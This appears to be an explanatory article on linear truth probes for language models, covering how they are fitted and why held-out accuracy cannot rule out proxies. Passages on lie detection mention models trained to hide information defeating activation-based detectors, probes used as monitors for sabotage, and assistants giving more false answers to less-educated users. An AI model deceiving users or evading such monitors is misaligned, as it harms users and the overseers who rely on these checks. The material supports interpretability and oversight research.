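# Held-out accuracy as a test of truth probes, and why it cannot rule out proxies

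## Truth probes and the question of what they read

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true or false from the numbers a language model computes while processing that statement. Its only input is a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, copied from one place inside the model. Researchers fit the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then test it on statements they held out.

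Probing began with image recognition, not truth. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted simple classifiers to the successive layers of image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points at once. Each classifier tested whether one part of the network contained any information about a given factor. The probe must not change the network it measures, so the network is trained first and its weights stay fixed while the probe learns. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) later set out the general scheme and pointed out that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

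The best-known early truth probes date from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on the internal vectors of two language models. On subjects absent from the probes' training, they classified an average of 71% of statements correctly for one model and 83% for the other. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes of this kind failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then used simpler statements and simpler probes, and argued that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, along a direction in the space of their internal vectors.

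### Why look inside the model

Language models sometimes produce falsehoods because training never supplied the fact, and sometimes even though they can produce the right answer. As an example of the second case, Marks and Tegmark cite tests in which assistants gave more false answers when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user. Asking the model whether its answer was true only yields another output that is just as doubtful, so a probe reads the model's internal activations instead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to scanning the brain of someone who is considering a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it.

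A language model may not have an internal representation of truth for a probe to find. Models are first trained to predict the next word, and this objective doesn't include truth. Azaria and Mitchell argue that truth helps with the prediction. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, and "The Earth orbits the sun" by a sentence about the other planets. A model that internally distinguishes true statements from false ones should therefore predict better. This argument makes an internal truth signal plausible but doesn't establish that one exists. Herrmann and Levinstein are sympathetic to the idea but call it only a live hypothesis.

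Much of the current interest in truth probes comes from lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. A truth probe can be used to detect lies by running it on the model's own answers. An answer is a candidate lie if the probe marks it false and the model gives the right answer under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that merely correlates with lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope needs far better evidence, and they judge it well out of reach. On models trained to hide something, the median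 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of their detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results in a test of catching sabotage, where falsehood probes outperformed competing monitors on two of the three largest models.

### From a sentence to a vector

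The model first splits the statement "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and the full stop is a single token, the statement has eight tokens. The model converts each token into a starting vector, and the eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to each token from that token and the ones before it. A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both operations as adding their results to a running vector, so each token's vector accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

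Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The sentence about Paris therefore produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers. A typical truth probe uses one of the 256 activations.

Truth probes usually use the activation at the last token, because information in these models flows only forwards. The sentences "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan." produce the same activations at every layer up to and including the word "in", so no probe could tell them apart there. Information about whether the statement is true can appear only from the country name onwards. The full stop comes after the whole sentence, so its activation can carry information about all of it.

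There is some evidence that the activation at a statement's full stop carries information about the whole statement. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that commas and full stops can hold information about the sentiment of the phrases before them, and sometimes matter as much to the model's output as the phrases themselves. To study truth, Marks and Tegmark gave a model a false statement about Chicago, followed by a request to judge it, and replaced single activations with those from a true version about Toronto. Replacements at the statement's last word and its full stop moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", which suggests that information about the full statement is stored there.

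Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this convention relies on the model to carry the signal to the end of the statement, when the natural place to look is the word that makes the statement true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both the last word and the full stop and saw no great change. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop because, at the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

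The layer matters more. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that early layers handle low-level features of the text, while the last layer mostly predicts the next token. In the 32-layer OPT-6.7b, one of their two models, they got the best results from layer 20, with an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 64% at the last layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers. But no single layer suits every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues obtained nearly perfect probes for simple facts in early to middle layers, but could read the truth of arithmetic statements only in much later layers.

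### Fitting the probe

The training material is a list of statements with labels. These examples are typical.

| Statement | Label | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | Marks and Tegmark |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | Marks and Tegmark |
| The Earth's tides are primarily caused by the gravitational pull of the moon. | true | Azaria and Mitchell |
| Ice sinks in water due to its higher density. | false | Azaria and Mitchell |

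Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most subjects, they started from a table of facts, wrote a true statement from one row, and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row. The resulting labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the model represents it as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may not represent it as either true or false. Researchers usually handle this by using only facts that the model very probably learned.

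Each statement goes through the model once, and the researcher stores one activation with its label. What remains is an ordinary classification problem. Most truth probes are linear, which means that the score is the activation times a direction, plus an offset:

$$s = \theta \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\theta$ is a vector of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The probe labels a statement "true" if its score is positive and "false" if it is negative. The vector $\theta$ gives a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

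There are two common ways to find the arrow. Logistic regression first converts the score into a number between 0 and 1,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

and treats it as the probability that the statement is true. A score of 0 gives 0.5; a score of 2 gives 0.88. For each training statement the method then charges a penalty, $-\log p$ if the statement is true and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is false. At a score of 2 the penalty is 0.13 for a true statement and 2.13 for a false one. A computer adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the total is as small as possible. The resulting $p$ looks like a degree of belief, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution against taking it for one: a value of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot separate statements of that sort.

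The other method needs no such search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

In a made-up case with two numbers per activation, two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 1). An offset of −9 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The true statements then score 1 and 9, and the false ones score −4 and −6. A new statement with activation (2, 2) scores 6 + 2 − 9 = −1, so the probe labels it false.

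Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even when both classify well. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature, which helps it classify these particular statements. The difference of means avoids this tilt as long as the second feature is equally common among true and false statements. If the feature is more common among the true ones, it shifts their average, and the resulting direction partly reflects that feature too. Neither method can distinguish the difference the researcher wants to find from other differences between the two groups.

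Some probes are more complex, such as the three-layer networks that Azaria and Mitchell used, but added complexity does not reliably improve accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared several methods and found that logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate. The difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network was less accurate than the top two.

### Accuracy, AUROC and proxies

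A probe's accuracy is the share of statements it labels correctly. Held-out accuracy is its accuracy on statements that it did not train on but that come from the same distribution as its training data. When half the statements are true, guessing gives 50%.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe's scores rank true statements above false ones, regardless of the labels the probe assigns. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

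Suppose three true statements score 4, 2 and −1, three false ones score 1, −2 and −3, and the probe labels a statement true if its score is above 0. It labels four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. There are nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement, and the true one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. If every score rises by 10 and the boundary stays at 0, the probe labels every statement true and its accuracy drops to 50%. The AUROC is still 0.89 because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

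*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Cooney and colleagues replicated that work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Both measures compare the probe's output with the labels, so neither can distinguish truth from a proxy, which is a property other than truth that agrees with truth on all or most of the statements used. Some proxies come from careless construction. If most sentences ending in "China" happened to be true, a probe could score well by detecting the word. To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Other proxies are harder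 to remove. True sentences tend to be likely sentences, and across the same city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) add two possible proxies for when a model is answering a user: whether the answer complies with the instructions, and whether it fits the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

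Suppose a truth probe labels 95% of unseen statements correctly. It may have found a signal for truth in the model's activations. But it could score about as well on these statements by using a signal for likely text, or for some property that nobody has named yet. The score alone therefore doesn't show which signal the probe uses.

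## How to run the held-out test

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements about cities, all built like "The city of Paris is in France." Each of 500 cities has one true and one false statement, and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. The researcher trains a truth probe on 700 statements and tests it on the other 300. The probe labels 285 of the 300 correctly, a held-out accuracy of 95%. The example is invented, but Poulis and colleagues used the same 70/30 split for each dataset.

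Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's correlation criterion requires a probe to predict well on held-out data from its own training distribution. A careless split or a dataset whose wording gives the answers away can produce a score of 95%, which seems to meet the criterion easily.

### Splitting the statements

Holding out 300 of the 1,000 statements at random would be a mistake here, because many cities would then have one statement in training and the other in the test. The two statements differ by a single word and have opposite labels, so a probe that had memorised "The city of Paris is in France" as true might also label "The city of Paris is in Japan" true.

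*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this effect in a dataset made of such pairs, though its labels mark conflicts between a text and a model's memory rather than truth. With a random split, held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

Leakage can also inflate a score. Suppose a different dataset had several statements about each city, all true for some cities and all false for others. After a random split, a probe could do well on the test just by recognising cities from the training set.

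The remedy is to split by group instead of by statement. In the example, the researcher assigns 350 cities to training and 150 to the test, keeping both statements about each city together. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put all statements with the same subject and object on one side of the split, so a statement and its negation stay together. This rule is slightly too weak for the city statements, because Paris with France and Paris with Japan are different pairs and could end up on opposite sides.

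All 1,000 statements share one sentence template, so no split can keep it out of the test, and the 95% accuracy applies only to statements of that form. If the researcher had several wordings of each fact, all the wordings of a fact would need to go on the same side of the split. The researcher could also hold out an entire template, but that would instead test whether the probe transfers to sentences unlike those it was trained on.

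Processing the activations can also leak information about the test statements into the probe. Many researchers subtract an average from every activation before fitting the probe. Poulis and colleagues compute that average from the training statements alone, which keeps the test statements from influencing the probe.

### Choosing the layer and the probe

A probe can be fitted at any layer of a 32-layer model, and in several ways at each layer. If the researcher tries them all on the 300 test statements and reports the best result, the score will be too high. Suppose every layer's probe had a true accuracy of 90%. Some would score higher than that on the 300 statements by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 93.6% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but picking the best result still biases the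 score upward.

A validation set prevents this. The researcher takes 70 of the 350 training cities, with their 140 statements, and uses them only for making choices:

1. Fit every candidate probe on the remaining 560 training statements.
2. Compare the candidates on the 140 validation statements and pick one layer and one method.
3. Refit that probe on all 700 statements.
4. Score it once on the 300 test statements.

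*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) follows this order in probing a model trained on the board game Othello. Where to put the boundary between "true" and "false" is also a choice, so it should be made using training or validation data.

With only 140 validation statements, a difference of a point or two between layers is mostly noise. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the training cities into, say, five groups, uses each group once for validation while fitting on the other four, and averages the results. The validation data need the same grouping as the test data. The probe that scored 0.244 under the leaky split came from *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, where the best layer reached about 0.88 under a sound split. The paper concludes that leaky accuracy is no guide to choosing a layer.

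Even a sound validation set may not show which layer is best. Poulis and colleagues report results for every layer, because probes that did almost equally well on simple city statements behaved very differently on negated ones. In one comparison across datasets, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report only the highest score that any layer reached. This maximum can show that some layer works well, but it overstates the score a researcher would get after choosing the layer in advance.

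A poor score is worth checking too. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe on one model scored at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534, while a software error was inserting the beginning-of-text marker twice. Fixing the error changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer.

### Sampling error

Another 300 city statements would probably not give exactly 285 correct answers. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits proportions near 0 or 1, where simpler formulas can give limits above 100%:

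$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of test statements, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.95$ and $n = 300$, the interval is centered at 0.944 with a margin of 0.025, so it runs from about 92% to 97%.

The formula assumes that the probe's errors are independent, but a probe that gets one statement about a city wrong may be more likely to get the other wrong too. If the probe always gets both statements about a city right or both wrong, the 300 statements provide only as much evidence as 150 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 90% to 97.5%. The interval also accounts only for chance in which statements were used for testing. Training on a different 700 statements would give a somewhat different probe, and repeating the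 whole procedure with several splits shows how much the accuracy varies.

Comparing two probes on the same test set calls for another method. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which considers only the statements that exactly one of the probes gets right. Suppose a second probe labels 279 of the 300 correctly. The original probe alone is right on 12 statements, and the second alone is right on 6. The test statistic is

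$$\chi^2 = \frac{(12-6)^2}{12+6} = 2$$

The usual threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the six extra correct answers are weak evidence that the original probe is better.

### Accuracy, AUROC or the Matthews coefficient

Accuracy is easy to interpret when half the statements are true, as they are here. When the classes are unequal, a probe can score well by favouring the larger one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this by measuring how closely the predicted labels follow the real ones:

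$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of true and false statements that the probe labels correctly. $FP$ is the number of false statements it labels true, and $FN$ is the number of true statements it labels false. A coefficient of 1 means every label is correct, 0 means the predictions are no better than random, and −1 means every label is wrong. The table compares two possible results, both with 285 correct labels out of 300.

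| | Balanced test | Unbalanced test |
|---|---|---|
| True statements labelled correctly | 144 of 150 | 270 of 270 |
| False statements labelled correctly | 141 of 150 | 15 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| MCC | 0.90 | 0.69 |

In the unbalanced test, the probe misses half of the false statements, but its accuracy doesn't show this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a multiclass version of the coefficient because their datasets also include statements that are neither true nor false.

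AUROC is the better measure when the boundary isn't settled yet, or when the goal is to measure how well a layer separates the two classes. Class balance doesn't systematically affect it. But AUROC cannot reveal a badly placed boundary, which matters once someone uses the probe. Accuracy and AUROC together are enough for a balanced test like the one in the example. A test with classes of unequal size should also include the Matthews coefficient.

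### Simple baselines

A baseline is the score a simpler method gets on the same test statements. Each baseline tests one explanation for the probe's 95% accuracy that doesn't involve truth.

The simplest method always predicts the more common label. In the example it scores 50%, so unequal classes can't explain the probe's score. If 90% of the statements were true, it would score 90%, and a probe that scored 95% would be much less impressive.

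The wording alone may also predict the label. To check, the researcher trains a classifier on the text alone, using the same split. Garg did this for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, using short sequences of words and letters as input. The classifier's accuracy was 0.46 on the city statements, which is within sampling error of chance, 0.62 on a collection of common claims, and 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another. Even a high score for a probe trained and tested on those number statements is therefore hardly evidence that it detects anything beyond the text.

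Datasets written by people can also leak. The two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, pairs each question with a true and a false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier reached 0.689 accuracy using six surface features of the answers, without seeing the questions.

Garg suggests expressing a probe's score as a share of the room above such a baseline:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

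With a words-only baseline of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, the city probe's accuracy is 90% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. If the baseline were 90%, the same accuracy would be only halfway. This fraction depends on how good the words-only classifier is, since a stronger one could find patterns that a weaker one misses.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows why a probe should be compared with a word-count baseline even when the probe wins. Its probes predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. They scored 94%, but a classifier that only counted words scored 83%, so much of the probes' score was achievable without the model. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the word counter to 39%. The model's activations did add something, but the 94% was a poor guide to how well the probes would do when the wording was misleading.

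Another baseline uses an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the statements through it and trains a new probe on the resulting activations. Belinkov cites studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information even from random features. This is possible because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, which a probe can learn to tell apart. If a probe scores 50% on the city statements with the untrained model and 95% with the trained one, the architecture alone does not explain the result, so the probe is relying on something the model acquired in training.

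### Control tasks

A probe is trained, so it may score highly by memorising. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 700 statements, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training statements is not evidence that it detects truth. Testing on held-out statements reduces this problem but does not remove it if words or names from the training statements recur in the test.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They worked with probes that label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or adverb. Their control task has the same form but arbitrary labels:

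1. List every distinct word in the texts.
2. Draw a random part of speech for each word, keeping the overall frequencies close to the real ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and test it on held-out text.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

The result is the control-task gap. The arbitrary labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. It does no better than chance on words that did not occur in training. Hewitt and Liang call the gap "selectivity", but other authors use that word for a probe's ability to avoid classifying statements as true or false when they are neither.

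They found these percentages using the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network learns arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. The gap between accuracy on real and arbitrary labels can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but had a larger gap there (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may do slightly better on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

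Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and truth is such a property. Unlike words, statements do not recur between training and test, so if every city statement received its own random label, no probe could do better than 50% on the held-out ones. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones would then add no information beyond the real-label accuracy.

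The control needs something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example to follow, although its probes do not concern truth. They predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Copying worked more often for activations from early positions in the reasoning, so a probe might score well just by detecting position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

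In the city example, the country can take the place of the position. Suppose the researcher picks a random label for each country and applies it to every statement naming that country. If the probe learns these labels with 90% accuracy, the gap is only 5 points. This shows that the probe can memorise countries, but not that it did so on the real task. In that task, each country is equally common in true and false statements, so memorising countries would score about 50%. If the researcher instead shuffles the real labels among statements naming the same country, the control should score about 50%, leaving a gap of 45 points that rules out the country as the explanation.

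*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task's assumption that only the probe itself can learn random labels, since the activations may already supply much of what the task requires. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on arbitrary labels. That would make it the worst at resisting memorisation among the probes compared, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the accuracy gap with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorised labels need a longer description than labels that follow a simple pattern in the activations.

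### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can mislead when the two succeed on different statements. For example, the wording might give away the label for half the statements in a dataset, while the activations separate true from false only in the other half. A words-only classifier would score 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, for 75% overall. The probe would also score 75%, with the halves reversed. The difference would be zero, even though the probe correctly labels all the statements on which the words-only classifier does no better than chance.

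Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both inputs at once. They train one probe on the baseline features $B$ joined to the activation $h$, and another on the same features joined to a vector of zeros, and take the difference in performance:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

In the imagined dataset, the combined probe could reach 100%, a gain of 25 points. It no longer has to extract information from the activations that the baseline already supplies.

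Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to re-examine how part-of-speech information changes across a model's layers. Ordinary subtraction suggested that this information fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the individual words fades, while the part that depends on context persists into deeper layers. For a truth probe, the baseline could be the words of the statement. A large gain would then rule out the possibility that the probe only repeats what a words-only classifier can find.

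Suppose the city probe responds to how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. The model learned in training that "The city of Paris is in France" is much more likely than "The city of Paris is in Japan". The majority baseline would still score 50%. A words-only classifier trained on 350 other cities could not learn which country Paris is in, and an untrained model would not have learned it either. Shuffling the labels within each country would break their link with likelihood as well as with truth, so the control-task gap would stay large. Conditional probing would count the likelihood signal as a gain over the words.

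The researcher could add the model's probability for each statement to the baseline features. Any remaining gain would then have to come from something beyond that number, but the source could still be a finer measure of likelihood inside the model or a proxy the researcher had not thought to include.

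## What a high score shows

If the baselines and controls rule out wording and memorised countries as explanations for the city probe's 95% accuracy, the researcher can conclude that, for statements of this form, the activations carry information about the labels that a simple classifier can extract. This is a weaker claim than that the model knows which statements are true.

### The correlation criterion

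Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose five criteria for judging a truth probe. The first, correlation, requires the probe to predict well on held-out data from the training distribution, though they set no fixed threshold. If a probe meets this criterion, they conclude that the layer holds information about truth "to some degree", but that the probe may still be picking up proxies. They summarize the result as showing that the model encodes information correlated with truth.

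They trace the criterion to two earlier proposals. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out conditions under which part of a language model represents a property. One of these, Information, requires that a pattern of activations, meaning the whole set a model produces on the inputs of some task, bear information about the property. This information depends on how activations vary with labels across many statements, so a single activation can't have any by itself. Harding's test is whether anyone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on test data falls below a chosen threshold.

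Under Herrmann and Levinstein's Accuracy requirement, a belief-like representation must be reasonably accurate, once decoded, on statements about which the model should have true beliefs. One of their two reasons is that attributing beliefs to a language model is worthwhile only if the beliefs help explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would explain very little.

The other reason comes from the philosophy of interpretation. Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued that making sense of someone's beliefs requires a principle of charity, which for Davidson means assuming that most of those beliefs are true. If a speaker of an unknown language utters the same phrase whenever it starts to rain, the phrase probably means that it is raining, but only if the speaker is usually right about the weather. If the speaker could be wrong about everything, any translation would fit. Herrmann and Levinstein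 point out that an interpreter would begin with beliefs about rain and chairs, not monetary policy. The same reasoning supports the usual practice of testing truth probes on settled facts that the model very probably learned.

By the principle of charity, poor accuracy on easy facts counts against a candidate for belief. But predicting the labels accurately is not enough to make something a belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. Their accuracy requirement can be tested only on claims with agreed labels, so held-out accuracy cannot directly show how a probe performs on one like "humans have free will."

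Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. A driver who consistently reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman allows that accuracy may be required for belief, but not for representation in general. If that is right, a model could represent truth well and still give poor answers because its later layers mishandle the information.

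### From an error rate to bits

Harding's version of the requirement has the advantage that a researcher can put a number on it. The mutual information between the label $Z$ and the activation $h$ is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. When half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

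Nobody can measure $H(Z \mid h)$ directly, but a probe's error rate $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

1. The probe computes its verdict $\hat{Z}$ from the activation alone. Processing data cannot add information about the label, so $I(Z;h) \geq I(Z;\hat{Z})$. This is the data-processing inequality.
2. For someone who knows the verdict, the only remaining question is whether the verdict is wrong.
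3. The uncertainty about that question is at most the binary entropy of the error rate, $H_b(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. It is lower if errors are more common for one verdict than for the other.

Putting these together gives

$$I(Z;h) \geq 1 - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

The city probe has an error rate of 5%. The binary entropy of that rate is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits, so the activations carry at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits about the label.

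| Accuracy | Lower bound in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

Sampling error in the accuracy also affects the bound, which falls to 0.60 bits at 92% accuracy, the lower end of the city probe's confidence interval. The formula also gives 0.71 bits for a probe that is right 5% of the time, because reversing all its classifications would make it right 95% of the time.

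Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive a similar bound from the probe's loss, and Harding adopts it. For balanced labels, the mutual information is at least 1 bit minus the probe's average log loss in bits. If the city probe gave a probability of 0.95 to whichever label it chose, its average loss would be 0.29 bits and the bound would again be 0.71. If it gave 0.999 each time, its choices and accuracy would be the same, but its confident errors would raise the loss and lower the bound to 0.50. The accuracy bound and the loss bound are both valid, so the researcher can use the higher one.

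A high held-out score shows that a probe predicts the labels well on one kind of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if whoever assigned it was right. They found that one of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true. Mislabeling is hardly a concern for statements about where cities are, since anyone can check the labels on a map.

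### The text already holds the information

The model computes its activations from the text, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot hold more information about the label than the text does. The text of a city statement settles whether it is true, so it holds the full bit, even when no model reads it. A lower bound of 0.71 bits therefore shows only that the activations keep at least that much of the information already in the text.

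Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every sentence produces different activations, then the activations determine the sentence and hold exactly as much information about the label as the text. They studied grammar in the language model BERT, but their argument applies to any property of a sentence. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied models that read from left to right, the kind that researchers usually probe for truth. They proved that, under standard conditions, different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

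Recovering the text is possible in practice as well. From the activations at every token in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error. They leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last token's activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovery as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

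The activation at the full stop therefore holds the full bit whatever the probe scores, and 0.71 is a lower bound on a quantity whose true value is 1. The proof also covers untrained models, so the mutual information is the same for the trained and untrained models, even though probes in the city example scored 95% on the trained model's activations and 50% on the untrained model's.

The difference is how easily a probe can extract the information. If we sorted the 1,000 city statements alphabetically and replaced each with its position in the list, the number would still identify the statement and so hold the full bit, but no simple rule would turn 412 into "true" or "false". A reader would have to find the statement in the list and then check it in an atlas. Extracting the answer from the words also takes outside knowledge, which a words-only classifier lacks. The linear probe lacks it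 too, but it succeeds on the activations because the model has already used what it learned in training to compute them, and they separate most true statements from false ones along a single direction.

A high score is evidence that the information is easy to extract, if the probe passes its checks. Ease of extraction is harder to define than mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. But a complex probe may compute much of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that extraction is easy. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring ease to others.

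Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate of that information was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

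*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information as how much a learner with limited data can get out of a representation. Information in this sense does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a model's processing can increase it. Activations can therefore hold more information about truth than the text does.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a simpler recommendation to interpret accuracy together with the probe's complexity. In the city example, the researcher would report that a linear probe trained on 700 statements reached 95% on new cities. A large network that needed 100,000 statements to reach 95% would be much weaker evidence that the information is easy to extract.

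### Decodable, computed and used

When a probe scores well, truth can be decoded from the model's activations for statements of the kind tested. We would need further evidence to conclude that the model computes whether each statement is true, or that it uses the answer.

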